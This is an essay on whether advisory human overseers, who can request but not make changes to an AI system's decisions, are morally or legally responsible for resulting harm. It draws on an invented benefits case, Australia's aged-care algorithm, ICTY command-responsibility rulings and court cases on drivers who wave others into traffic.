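# Responsibility of human overseers who can recommend but not override an AI system's decisions

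## Overseers who may ask for a change but cannot make one

Human overseers watch what an AI system does and respond when it goes wrong. Governments rely heavily on them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, reported that more than forty United States government policies already required human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. Many overseers can correct the system themselves, but an advisory overseer can only recommend or request a change, and the system or someone else decides whether to make it. Neither law nor philosophy has settled whether an advisory overseer is responsible if the system then does harm, and an invented case helps to show why.

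Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to set each claimant's weekly housing payment. A reviewer sees every decision on the morning it takes effect, next to the claimant's file. She can only file a change request with a few lines of explanation. The system may then recalculate the payment or leave it alone, without giving a reason, and nobody else in the office reads the requests. She opens the file of a man whose payment the system has cut to zero. His employer changed its name, and the system has counted the old and new names as two jobs with two wages. She files a request that explains the mistake. The payment stays at zero, the man falls behind with his rent, and two months later he loses his flat. The reviewer was the only person who saw the error, and she did all she could to correct it.

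Assessors in Australia's aged care system are in nearly this position. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much government-funded care an older person gets at home. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that a trained assessor gathers the information for the tool but cannot change the resulting classification, even when convinced on clinical grounds that it is wrong. Assessors may now escalate complex cases and alter what they enter, but they still cannot override the algorithm. The health department can change a result on review. By early June 2026 it had finalised 606 of the 989 requests for review since the launch. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so it changed nearly three in five of the results it ruled on. Most of the other requests ended because the applicants withdrew or the requests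 had no legal standing. These figures don't give the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are not a fair sample. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation of the tool, reported in October, had not tested how often the algorithm errs either, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### Who has the last word

Most writing on human oversight concerns the reverse arrangement, in which the AI system recommends and a person decides. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, is testing a model that picks out welfare claims that may need checking, while staff make every decision on those claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The usual worry there is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, which keeps officials from using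 their power to disagree. The benefits reviewer, by contrast, disagreed correctly and in time, but it made no difference. The two arrangements can overlap in practice, because the AI system effectively decides when an official approves whatever it proposes, and the overseer effectively decides when the system grants every change request.

The standard labels for human oversight describe where a person stands in the process, but responsibility depends more on what happens when the person and the system disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the common scheme, in which a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop more loosely, as an individual involved in a single, particular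 algorithmic decision, which includes the benefits reviewer. Judged by what happens in a disagreement, an overseer's powers run from weak to strong roughly as follows.

1. Watching. The reviewer can read the decisions and do nothing else.
2. Advising. She can send a comment or a request, and nobody has to reply. (Remote assistance to driverless cars, in which a person at a distance advises a vehicle that goes on driving itself, can work like this.)
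3. Requesting, with a right to an answer. Someone must grant the request or refuse it and give reasons.
4. Delaying. She can hold a decision back for a set time, after which it takes effect whether she likes it or not.
5. Stopping. She can halt the system but cannot choose what it does instead. This is stop power.
6. Overriding. She can replace or reverse a decision, whatever the system would have done.

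The European Union's AI Act treats overriding an output and stopping the system as separate powers. Under its rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers of high-risk systems should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and, separately, to bring the system to a safe halt. The distinction makes sense because a stronger power is not always more useful. A stop button in the benefits office would freeze thousands of correct payments and still not pay the man's rent, whereas the power to delay the cut by a fortnight might have saved his flat.

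*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" for nearly this whole range, from flagging a case to halting a process. It defines the capacity to intervene as requiring understanding together with "control or causal influence". This wording passes over the hard part, which is the difference between control and influence. A change request never amounts to control, though it has influence if anyone ever acts on it.

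### Three ways to lack power

An overseer may lack the power to change a decision because the interface has no control for doing so. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the software that disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use for first decisions. Without amending the regulation, the agency configured the software so that examiners could no longer use one particular rule to direct a decision. Those examiners decide claims and do not oversee an AI system, but an overseer who must work through similar software also cannot use an option it leaves out. The omission leaves no trace, and Talbert points out that a court reading the record has no basis for asking why nobody took a route that the software never offered.

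Sometimes an override exists, but the rules forbid overseers from using it for some decisions. Papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law include a draft notice from October 2025 about the new assessment manual. Under the draft, assessors could use the aged-care tool's override function to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care, but they "should not use the override function" to move a person from one level of ongoing home support to another. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, at a Senate inquiry the following year, Senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was if they could not override the algorithm.

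Finally, an overseer may have a control and permission to use it, but find it impractical to use. If the benefits reviewer has an override button but must review 400 files in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Her manager might also count every override against her productivity target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that overseers have real authority only if overriding carries no such career penalty. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish whether an overseer is permitted to act from whether acting is feasible, given the time, effort and cost. Oversight that fails in any of these ways is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but cannot change outcomes.

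The three cases are not equivalent when assigning blame, though. A reviewer with no override button could not have reversed the decision. One who had a button but was ordered not to press it could have reversed it by disobeying. One who feared for her job could have reversed it too, at the risk of losing that job, and people do sometimes owe it to others to accept a loss, though seldom a ruinous one. "I had no power" is a fact when the reviewer without a button says it, but it is closer to an excuse when either of the others does, and that excuse may be good or poor.

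### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsibility" has at least six senses. A person may have caused a harm, deserve blame for it, owe compensation, be criminally liable, have to explain what happened, or hold a role with duties, as a lifeguard is responsible for a beach even when nobody is swimming. Several senses often apply to the same person, which makes them easy to confuse. For example, an inquiry may call a reviewer to explain a decision because the case was assigned to her, and by the end of the hearing treat the decision as her fault.

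Blame has the strictest requirements, which philosophers usually give as control and knowledge. According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an agent is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among a suitable set of alternatives. The reviewer meets the knowledge condition, since she understood the error exactly. She seems to fail the control condition, although much depends on how much control it requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a test called tracing, under which a system's behaviour must lead back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager whom an organisation names as responsible fails this test if he neither understands the system nor can change it. It is less clear whether the reviewer passes, because she did understand and might have had influence.

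Matthias used the control condition to argue that learning machines create a responsibility gap, his term for a harm that an automated system causes and for which no person seems fairly answerable. Ordinarily, he observed, the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. People who lose control of a machine also lose responsibility for it. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover from Earth through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses the rover in a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the cost. If the rover instead steers itself, learning from pictures of the ground it has already crossed, and drives into a hole, the operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias expected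 such cases to become more common as learning machines spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* states more generally that people become less responsible for a technology as they become less able to control it or intervene in it.

In that general form, the argument seems to clear the reviewer. Even if she is innocent, that is no evidence that everyone else is, so it does not follow that there is a responsibility gap. Matthias traced the loss of control to machines that learn, run too fast for a person to follow, or know more than their operators, and he thought human supervision of many of them was impossible or too expensive. In the benefits office, supervision worked. The reviewer caught the mistake on the first morning, but she could not correct it because somebody had designed her job that way. She would have been just as helpless if the system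 had been a fixed table of rules that learned nothing.

Matthias also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most purposes, but the benefits case suggests keeping them apart. To see why, we can compare the reviewer who filed her request with one who saw the same error, shrugged and closed the file.

| Sense of "responsible" | She files a request and the system ignores it | She sees the error and files nothing |
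|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | No | Only if the system would have granted the request |
| Deserves blame | Not on the control condition | For neglecting her job, yes; for the lost flat, open to argument |
| Owes compensation | Unlikely; the office is the natural payer | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Is criminally liable | No | Very unlikely |
| Must explain | Yes | Yes |
| Holds a role with duties | Yes, and she carried them out | Yes, and she failed in them |

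Both reviewers are responsible in the last two senses, and neither is likely to have committed a crime or to have to pay for the flat. The difficult entries are cause and blame in the right-hand column. If the system grants 95 requests in 100, the silent reviewer's failure to ask is very probably why the man lost his home. If it grants two in 100, he would almost certainly have lost the flat anyway, though her silence was still a failure at work. She may not know how often the system grants requests, and the office may never have kept count.

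There are five main views of where responsibility lies. The first is that overseers are not responsible for outcomes they could not prevent. The second is that if other people act on an overseer's signal because they believe it is sound, the overseer shares responsibility for what they do. The third is that the job includes a duty to object and, if no answer comes, to take the objection to someone with more authority. The fourth goes further and holds that a person who accepts the job knowing its limits accepts responsibility for what happens under it. The fifth places responsibility on those who set up oversight without the power to change decisions, and regards an overseer who takes the blame as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who is blamed for a system they barely controlled.

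## The view that no one answers for what they could not prevent

The simplest defence of the benefits reviewer is that she could not have saved the man's flat, and that nobody answers for what they could not prevent. As an argument it runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. An advisory overseer has no control over what the system decides.
3. Therefore an advisory overseer is not responsible for the outcome of the system's decision.

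"Responsible" here means blameworthy or liable.

The conclusion follows only if "control" means the same thing in both premises. If it means the power to settle the outcome, an advisory overseer lacks control by definition, but responsibility may not always require that much. If it means any real ability to affect the outcome, responsibility more plausibly requires control, but an advisory overseer may have it. A reviewer whose requests succeed 95 times in 100, for example, plainly affects what happens. The argument is strongest where requests achieve nothing, because the overseer then lacks control in either sense.

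### Ought implies can

Philosophers often support the link between blame and control with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) applies this reasoning to a bank robber, and it extends easily to the reviewer. If she deserves blame for the loss of the flat, she ought to have prevented it. If she ought to have prevented it, she could have. But she could not have prevented it, so she does not deserve the blame.

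David Widerker, a philosopher of free will, expresses the same thought as a question: the accused can ask her critics what they would have had her do. The reviewer who filed a request can ask this with some confidence. If her colleague who saw the error and closed the file asked it, critics would immediately reply that the colleague should have filed a request too.

However, the argument needs a more precise sense of "could". The encyclopedia describes a man who hands his wallet to a mugger. In one sense he could have refused, because he controlled his arm and knew what refusing involved. In another sense he could not, because he valued his life far more than the money, as any reasonable person would. The encyclopedia says it is unclear which sense matters. The same doubt applies to a reviewer who has an override button but would lose her job for pressing it. "Ought implies can" also allows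 blame for an earlier choice. A man who turns violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself throwing a punch, but he could have refused the drink. Some people would say something similar about an overseer who accepts a powerless post.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reached much the same link between responsibility and control by asking when oversight works. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

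- causal power, the power to make a relevant change to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk.

On this account, a person is morally responsible if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer is thus one who is morally responsible and has the right intentions.

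The benefits reviewer understood the error, acted on it and wanted to put it right, so she lacked only causal power. Sterz and colleagues exclude from causal power "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence a system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a setting where the human's actions are ignored by default. The second example fits a request form that nobody reads. A stop button that would halt an entire production line for no good reason is still a real option, though an unattractive one.

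Sterz and colleagues give a less definite answer for an overseer whose requests sometimes succeed. They define causal power as the power to establish a "sufficient" causal connection, and they leave "sufficient" vague on purpose because some settings demand more than others. For a tool that makes recommendations to a university admissions committee, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard an output and then report the problem to the provider. But an overseer who can disregard an output already has more power than the benefits reviewer. They also warn against reading their definition of responsibility as a legal one.

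### Effective control in international criminal law

The firmest legal statement of the view comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague that closed in 2017. Under Article 7(3) of its statute, a superior was criminally responsible for a subordinate's crimes if he knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. This doctrine, known as command responsibility, punishes a failure to act, so the judges had to decide who had been able to act.

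In the Čelebići case, prosecutors argued that substantial influence over the perpetrators was enough for command responsibility. The Appeals Chamber ruled in February 2001 that a superior must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent subordinates' offences or punish the offenders, and that substantial influence short of this is not enough. *Effective control v. substantial influence*, published by the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, reproduces the ruling (paragraph 266 of the judgment).

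The Chamber's reason was narrower than the philosophers'. It found too little support in state practice and earlier judgments for convicting superiors on influence alone, but it did not say that influential people are blameless. The moral principle does appear elsewhere in the case law. In the trial of Dario Kordić, the ICTY judges adopted an earlier ruling that international law "cannot oblige a superior to perform the impossible", so a superior answers only for failing to take measures within his powers.

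The ICTY trial judges found that Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had "tremendous influence and power" in Central Bosnia, played an important role in military matters and at times even issued orders. But he was a civilian outside the formal command structure and had no authority to prevent the crimes or punish the soldiers who committed them, so the judges found him not liable as a superior under Article 7(3). According to the ICTY's *Judgement of Trial Chamber III in the Kordic and Cerkez Case* (2001), his co-accused, the brigade commander Mario Čerkez, was liable as a superior for attacks by his own troops on three places. Čerkez was not responsible for the massacre of more than 100 people at Ahmići, although he had attended a military planning meeting the day before, because a military police battalion that he did not command carried out the attack.

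Judges consider actual power rather than formal titles, which can help or harm the accused. Sefer Halilović was Chief of the Main Staff of the Bosnian army when its soldiers killed 38 people in two villages in September 1993. According to the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Sefer Halilović* (2007), the trial judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that he had effective control over the killers. The Appeals Chamber accepted that a reasonable court could find that soldiers had not followed his orders, according to IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*. An order that nobody follows has no more effect than the reviewer's change request. Conversely, a man with no official appointment can be a superior if troops obey him, so a job description that calls someone an adviser would not prove that they lack control.

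Several smaller rulings also bear on overseers. The Kordić trial judges observed that a signature may be purely formal. Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator was a military commander* records that they also cited an older case in which a name on a distribution list showed only that someone meant to keep that person informed. Similarly, the benefits reviewer sees every decision, but this does not prove that she can change any of them. In the Hadžihasanović case, the Appeals Chamber held that even if nobody else had authority over a detachment of fighters, it did not follow that the accused general had it. By the same reasoning, the reviewer did not control the housing decision merely because only she saw what was wrong with it. In Popović, the Chamber held that material ability takes account of everything that might impede a superior, which would help an overseer who formally has an override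 but only 72 seconds to review each file.

The analogy has limits. Command responsibility concerns crimes committed by people under someone's authority, and an AI system commits no crimes. The ability to intervene is also not enough to establish command responsibility. In Halilović, the Appeals Chamber noted that a police officer may be able to prevent and punish crimes in his district without being the criminals' superior. But judges applying the doctrine required actual power before blaming anyone for failing to use it, even when the crimes were among the gravest.

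### Responsible without an alternative

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (Fischer, 2012) gives an example of the kind Frankfurt invented. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that lets a computer monitor how Jones is inclined to vote. If Jones leans towards anyone but Obama, the computer will make him choose Obama. Jones decides on Obama by himself, so the computer does nothing. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as he would be without the chip.

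John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain such cases by distinguishing two kinds of control. Regulative control is access to alternatives. Guidance control is acting through one's own deliberation, provided that this deliberation responds to reasons. If Jones had found the case for the other candidate stronger, and the chip had not intervened, the faculties he actually used would have led him to vote for that candidate. Jones therefore has guidance control but lacks regulative control, and Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for responsibility. They also give an example that doesn't involve a brain implant. A learner called Sally steers a car with dual controls to the right, where the instructor wants to go. The instructor would have taken over if she had tried to steer anywhere else. Sally guides the car to the right, although it would have gone there whatever she did.

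Fischer concedes that most philosophers who think about these cases may be unconvinced. Critics argue that if Jones's earlier thoughts do not determine his choice, he can at least begin to choose differently before the chip reacts, so he does have an alternative. If his thoughts do determine it, they argue, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. Fischer replies that the remaining alternatives, such as an involuntary eyebrow twitch that alerts Black, are too slight to explain why we hold Jones responsible.

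Even if Frankfurt was right, his examples do not show that the benefits reviewer is responsible. Jones casts his own vote and Sally turns the wheel, but the reviewer did not cut the payment. She guided only her own request, which opposed the cut. The examples do count against the claim that nobody answers for what they could not prevent. Suppose instead that she disliked the man and asked the system to stop his payment, and it did so because she asked. Unknown to her, it would have stopped the payment that afternoon anyway. She could not have prevented the loss, but she brought it about, and most people would think her responsible. William Rowe draws the same conclusion about someone who switches a train onto a track where a dog is tied, when a bystander would otherwise have thrown the switch.

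A better version of the view is that nobody answers for an outcome they neither helped bring about nor could have prevented. This still excuses the reviewer who filed her request, but not the malicious reviewer.

One experiment suggests that overseers' feelings of responsibility depend more on having a choice than on being able to prevent harm. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered each group six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants with a single action reported feeling less responsible than the others, while those with two felt no less responsible than those with six. However, their answers may partly reflect earlier crashes.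 Most participants were new to the task, and their feelings are weak evidence of how responsible they were. They also chose what the drone did, unlike advisory overseers.

### When influence is enough for guilt

The judges who cleared Kordić of command responsibility still convicted him under Article 7(1), which covers anyone who plans, instigates, orders, commits or aids and abets a crime. They found that he had helped plan the attacks on Muslim villages, instigated them and ordered them, and sentenced him to 25 years. They held him responsible even though he was a politician who took no part in the killing, because he had played his part "as surely as the men who fired the guns", in the words of the ICTY summary. The Appeals Chamber upheld the sentence in December 2004, VOA News reported.

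A person who lacked effective control does not answer as a superior for crimes he failed to stop, but he can still answer for crimes he promoted. Ordering a crime requires the authority to order, but no formal rank. Aiding and abetting requires even less. Under the test the ICTY judges used in Kordić, the helper must do something specifically directed to assist, encourage or lend moral support to the crime, he must know that it assists, and it must have a substantial effect on the crime. The test does not require proof that he could have stopped the crime.

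It therefore matters whether an advisory overseer uses her influence for or against the harm. Lacking an override does not excuse an overseer who recommends a harmful decision, or who feeds the system false information so that it makes one. The reviewer's limited influence was used against the harm. A colleague who says nothing is harder to classify, but closing a file in silence does not seem much like an act directed to assisting anything.

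Some people who command nobody could still stop a crime by speaking up, but they are not liable under the law of command responsibility if they keep quiet. Geoffrey Nice, who led the prosecution of Kordić, told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting that the ruling might have "rather serious" implications for the cases against other politicians. If someone has enough influence, it is hard to see why he should escape blame merely because nobody had to obey him.

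### Whether a power to report is control

Some judgments narrow this gap by treating a power to start proceedings as a sign of control. In Blaškić (2004), the Appeals Chamber described the signs of effective control as those showing a power to prevent, to punish, or to "initiate measures leading to proceedings" against the perpetrators. Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had effective authority and control over the subordinates* records that the trial judges in Aleksovski (1999) held that a civilian superior need not be able to impose sanctions himself if his position obliges him to report crimes and his reports are likely to trigger an investigation or disciplinary measures. The trial judges in Brđanin repeated the test in 2004. Later appeal rulings have sometimes used narrower wording. In Ndahimana, a Rwandan case from 2013, the Appeals Chamber mentioned only the power to prevent or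 punish.

Under the Aleksovski test, a power to report counts when somebody is likely to act on the report. The benefits reviewer's power fails this test. Her job includes reporting errors, but no human reads her requests, and in this case the system did nothing with them. An Australian aged-care assessor who escalates a complex case comes closer to passing, if the people who receive the case usually act on it. The judges gave no figure for how likely action must be, so the line between influence and control becomes a matter of degree.

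However, the test fits AI poorly for two reasons. First, the civilian in Aleksovski already had to be above the perpetrators in a hierarchy, and a change request gives the reviewer no such position over the system or the office. Second, the test counts reports made after the crime because they can lead to punishment. Nobody can punish an AI system in that sense, so a report about its decisions amounts to control only if it arrives in time to change them. A report that an engineer reads three months later might spare other claimants, but it would not have kept this man in his flat.

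The Tokyo tribunal that tried Japanese leaders after the Second World War was stricter about people who stop at a first complaint. Foreign Minister Hirota received reports of the atrocities at Nanking in December 1937 and raised them with the War Ministry. He accepted its assurances, although reports kept arriving for at least a month. He did not command the army, but the tribunal found him criminally negligent for not insisting before the Cabinet on immediate action. Unlike the reviewer, Hirota could have taken his objection elsewhere. His case counts against an overseer who sends one request and then drops the matter when a more senior person would have listened. Rules for corporate advisers raise the same issue.

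### The harm and the silence

The colleague who saw the error and filed nothing is in a different position from both Hirota and the reviewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a close parallel in which Bob sees a man being robbed and beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police is not worth the trouble. He does not know that every telephone in the city is out of order. Bob does not seem responsible for failing to call the police, since he could not have called them, but he may well be responsible for failing to try.

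If the system would have ignored her request, the silent colleague is like Bob. She is responsible for not trying to prevent the loss of the flat, but not for the loss itself. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for this because it makes people responsible for particular aspects of the world, and whether to file a request was entirely up to her. A disciplinary panel could fairly warn her for neglecting her work, but could not fairly hold her responsible for a man losing his home.

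Fischer and Ravizza once defended the general rule that people are responsible for failing to do something only if they could have done it, even if responsibility for an action requires no alternative. They reasoned that someone who does nothing has no action to guide, so the only control left is regulative control, the ability to do otherwise. They later withdrew the rule, and the case of a lazy lifeguard gives a reason to doubt it. The lifeguard does not even consider saving a drowning swimmer. Unknown to him, if he had considered it, an overwhelming fear would have kept him from trying. His laziness still seems to be his own fault, even though he could not have tried.

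The distinction between harm and silence protects the colleague only if a request would have been useless. If the system grants most requests, she cannot excuse herself by saying that hers might have failed, because a chance of failure is a weaker excuse than being unable to prevent the harm. The ICTY judges drew a similar line for superiors when they required the prosecution to prove that a commander had effective control, but not to prove as a separate element that his failure to act caused the crimes.

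The reviewer's beliefs also matter. Bob thought his telephone worked, so his decision not to call shows how little he cared about the man outside. A reviewer whose requests have changed nothing in three years may close the file because she thinks another request would be pointless. She has a better excuse than Bob, but not a complete one, because she could be wrong about this request, and a dated note explaining the mistake might help the man in her case win an appeal.

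## The view that a signal others rely on carries responsibility

People may act on an advisory overseer's signal even though she cannot make them act. Suppose the benefits office releases each day's payments once the reviewer has marked the files as checked, and one morning she marks a file she has not opened. The payment is wrong, and a tenant loses his home. She could not order the payment, and her manager was free to read the file himself. But he trusted her mark, and on the second view his reliance on it makes her partly responsible.

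The same question arises when one driver waves another through traffic. The signaller has no authority over the other driver, who can stay put. But if the other driver pulls out and hits somebody, some courts hold that the signaller may have to pay part of the damages. A claim in negligence, the law of careless harm, requires a duty to take care, a breach of that duty and a resulting injury. Most of the argument about waving concerns the duty. Judges who find one often quote Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1922 that anyone who chooses to act, even as a favour, may acquire a duty to act carefully.

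### An "all clear" from the doorsill

On 11 August 2008, Jacob Key stopped his employers' plumbing truck in a queue of southbound traffic near Pendleton, Indiana, and left a gap at a side street. John Owens was waiting there to turn left across both southbound lanes, but Key's truck and the queue behind it blocked his view of the far lane. Key checked his mirrors, then stood on the doorsill and looked back up the road. He saw nothing coming and waved to Owens that the way was clear. Owens crept out into the path of Dewayne Hamilton, who was riding a motorcycle above the speed limit in the far lane. The collision threw Hamilton over the truck and seriously injured him.

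Hamilton sued Key and his employers, but not Owens. The jury put Hamilton's damages at $2.2 million and assigned 50% of the fault to Owens, 45% to Key and 5% to Hamilton himself. Key and his employers therefore owed $990,000. The Indiana Court of Appeals upheld the judgment by two to one in *Jacob Key, Ted J. Brown and Sally A. Brown v. Dewayne Hamilton* (2012), usually known as Key v. Hamilton.

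The defence pointed out that traffic law already required Owens to give way. The majority replied that one person's duty does not rule out another's, and that a police officer directing traffic at the junction would also have owed a duty of care. They also thought the harm was foreseeable. Owens had testified that the wave did not change how carefully he pulled out, but that he would not have pulled out without it.

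Hamilton never saw the wave, so he did not rely on it, just as a benefits claimant may never have heard of the reviewer. The majority still held that Key owed him a duty. A New York appeals court took the same approach in Dolce v. Sheridan. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Driver Who Had Right of Way But Allowed Another Driver to Turn* (2013), drivers who signal owe a duty to pedestrians, passengers and other motorists as well as to the person they signal to.

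However, the Indiana majority set a limit, writing that the "commonly used courtesy wave will never be sufficient to create a duty". Key owed a duty because he had inspected the traffic thoroughly, with Owens watching, and then signalled that it was clear.

Judge Mathias, dissenting, thought this got the incentives backwards, because a driver who looks before waving can be sued while one who waves without looking, which is far worse behaviour, is protected. Mathias also argued that Owens could not delegate his duty to give way, so the wave could only mean that Key would not hit him.

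The majority's rule fits Owens's reliance, since a driver who has just climbed out to look is more believable than one who waves from behind the wheel. But Mathias was right about the incentive, because an overseer under the same rule would do better to tick a box than to write "I have read the whole file and the payment is correct". The problem largely disappears if checking is her job, because then she is also at fault for not looking.

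### What a wave can reasonably mean

A New Jersey trial judge went further than the Indiana majority, finding that a driver who waved another into traffic owed her a duty even though he had not inspected the road from a doorsill. According to FindLaw's *Thorne v. Miller*, Donald Cook stopped in the slow lane of a busy road in February 1994 and twice waved Lori Miller out of a car park. She crossed in front of him and hit a car in the fast lane, which then hit another. Judge Wells ruled in 1998 that Cook owed a duty of care because he could foresee that Miller would rely on him and could have glanced in his mirror. Wells added that a driver who cannot check should not take on the job of directing traffic. The judge did not decide whether Cook had breached the duty. A jury would have to settle whether his wave meant that both lanes were clear or only that Miller could pull out in front of him.

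Wells supported the duty with Judge Learned Hand's formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the loss, L. A glance in a mirror takes almost no effort and a crash can kill, so B is less than PL.

For an advisory overseer, P also depends on whether anyone acts on her reports. Suppose that reading a file takes £2 of the reviewer's time and that one file in 200 contains an error that would cost the claimant £5,000. If the office corrects every error she reports, the expected loss from skipping a file is £25, so she should read it. If the office corrects only two in 100, the expected loss falls to 50p, and on this formula alone she need not read it. An office that ignores its reviewers' reports therefore has a weaker case against a reviewer who stops reading files.

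The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Nolde Bros., Inc. v. Wray* (1980) shows how much a signaller's responsibility depends on what he could see. Hugh Reese, a delivery driver, was waiting in a left-turn lane when Alphus Wray stopped opposite him, wanting to cross. Wray said that Reese waved him on twice, but Reese said he had only thrown up his hands in disgust. Wray crossed, "totally relying" on the gesture, he said, and collided with his cousin Curtis in a lane to the right of Reese's truck. A jury awarded Curtis $75,000 against Wray and Reese's employer.

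The judges accepted that a careless signal can be negligent, but they set aside the verdict against the employer. Wray could see that Reese was sitting on the left of the cab and had no view of the lanes to his right, so Wray could not reasonably have taken the gesture to mean that those lanes were clear. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives a reviewer 72 seconds for each file cannot reasonably treat her tick as proof that the payment is correct.

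Other courts have disagreed about how far responsibility for a signal extends. In New York, a driver named Mrnacaj allegedly gestured to another, Salian, to pull out of a driveway into his lane, and she continued into the next lane. New York Appellate Digest's *Although Mrnacaj Gestured That Salian Could Pull Out of a Driveway* (2023) reports that Mrnacaj had a duty to signal with reasonable care, but could not have foreseen that she would keep going. However, Wickert's *Punishing Common Courtesy* (2014) reports that a Massachusetts court in 2003 rejected a signaller's defence that he had vouched only for his own lane.

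An AI system's interface can remove much of this doubt by defining each signal. A button labelled "approve" might mean that the reviewer found no arithmetical error, or that the claimant is entitled to nothing. If the office has never said which, it has the same problem as the jury in Cook's case.

### Courts that leave the duty with the driver who moves

Many courts reject the duty altogether. In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), a California Court of Appeal case, a driver named Cherry was waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic when Ellington stopped and gestured that it was safe. She turned and hit Gilmer's motorcycle. The court dismissed Gilmer's claim against Ellington because California law requires a turning driver to check each lane, whatever another driver signals.

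The judges gave three further reasons for not holding the signalling driver liable. A polite driver who gives up his right of way does nothing morally wrong. He is badly placed to judge the danger, because mirrors distort distance and he cannot know how fast the other car will turn. And if signallers were liable, turning drivers would look less carefully and other drivers would become less courteous. The judges conceded that the harm was foreseeable and closely connected with the gesture, but decided that this did not outweigh the reasons against liability.

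In Ohio, it doesn't matter what the signaller meant. Yvette McKinney waved to Ruth Mears, who turned left and hit a third car. McKinney testified that she meant only for Mears to edge forward and look, while Mears took the wave as an assurance that nothing was coming. In *Duval v. Mears* (1991), the Ohio Court of Appeals treated their disagreement as immaterial because McKinney owed Mears no duty either way. It followed the state's Supreme Court, which had called a truck driver's signal an act of "courtesy, not obligation" in *Van Jura v. Row*. In that case, the truck blocked the turning driver's view and he relied entirely on the signal, so even complete reliance did not create a duty.

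Ohio makes an exception for children. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals, an earlier ruling, Bell v. Giamarco, held that a driver who helps a young child across the road must do so carefully, because a child may rely on a signal where an adult has no right to. In Irion v. Debolt, however, an Alberta judge dismissed a claim against a driver who waved a child over a crossing and into the path of a car in the next lane.

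*Right-Of-Way* (2020), a Canadian law firm's article on Mondaq, reports that nearly all Canadian decisions likewise find the signaller not liable. The exception is Makonin v. Chartrand (British Columbia, 1993), in which the judge assigned 40% of the fault to a driver who had waved and 35% to the driver who hit the victim. The finding did not bind the driver who waved, because he was not a party to the case. Another Mondaq article considers the question less settled, because an Ontario judge cited Makonin in 2016 when sending a claim against a cement-truck driver to trial. That ruling is weak support for a duty, because the defence had accepted, for that hearing, that a jury could find the driver negligent if he was the one who waved.

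### People whose job is to signal

Much of the reasoning in California and Ohio depends on the wave being a favour. A worry about discouraging courtesy would not excuse a careless air traffic controller, whose job is to direct aircraft. Overseers also signal as part of their job, so they are closer to the people who guide cranes and reversing lorries. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, requires those people to be trained for the role and says a driver who loses sight of the signaller should stop immediately (*Banksmen and signallers*, 2024).

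Courts have held crane signallers at fault. Papers Past's *Supreme Court £4906 Damages For Injured Watersider* reports a 1958 New Zealand case in which a swinging load of potatoes hit a dock worker, Douglas Lindsay. The jury found that both the crane driver and the hatchman, who guides the driver from beside the ship's hold, were negligent. Neither had to pay, because the jury found the shipping company that had hired the crane responsible for both. In Key v. Hamilton, the signaller's employers were also liable, along with the signaller himself.

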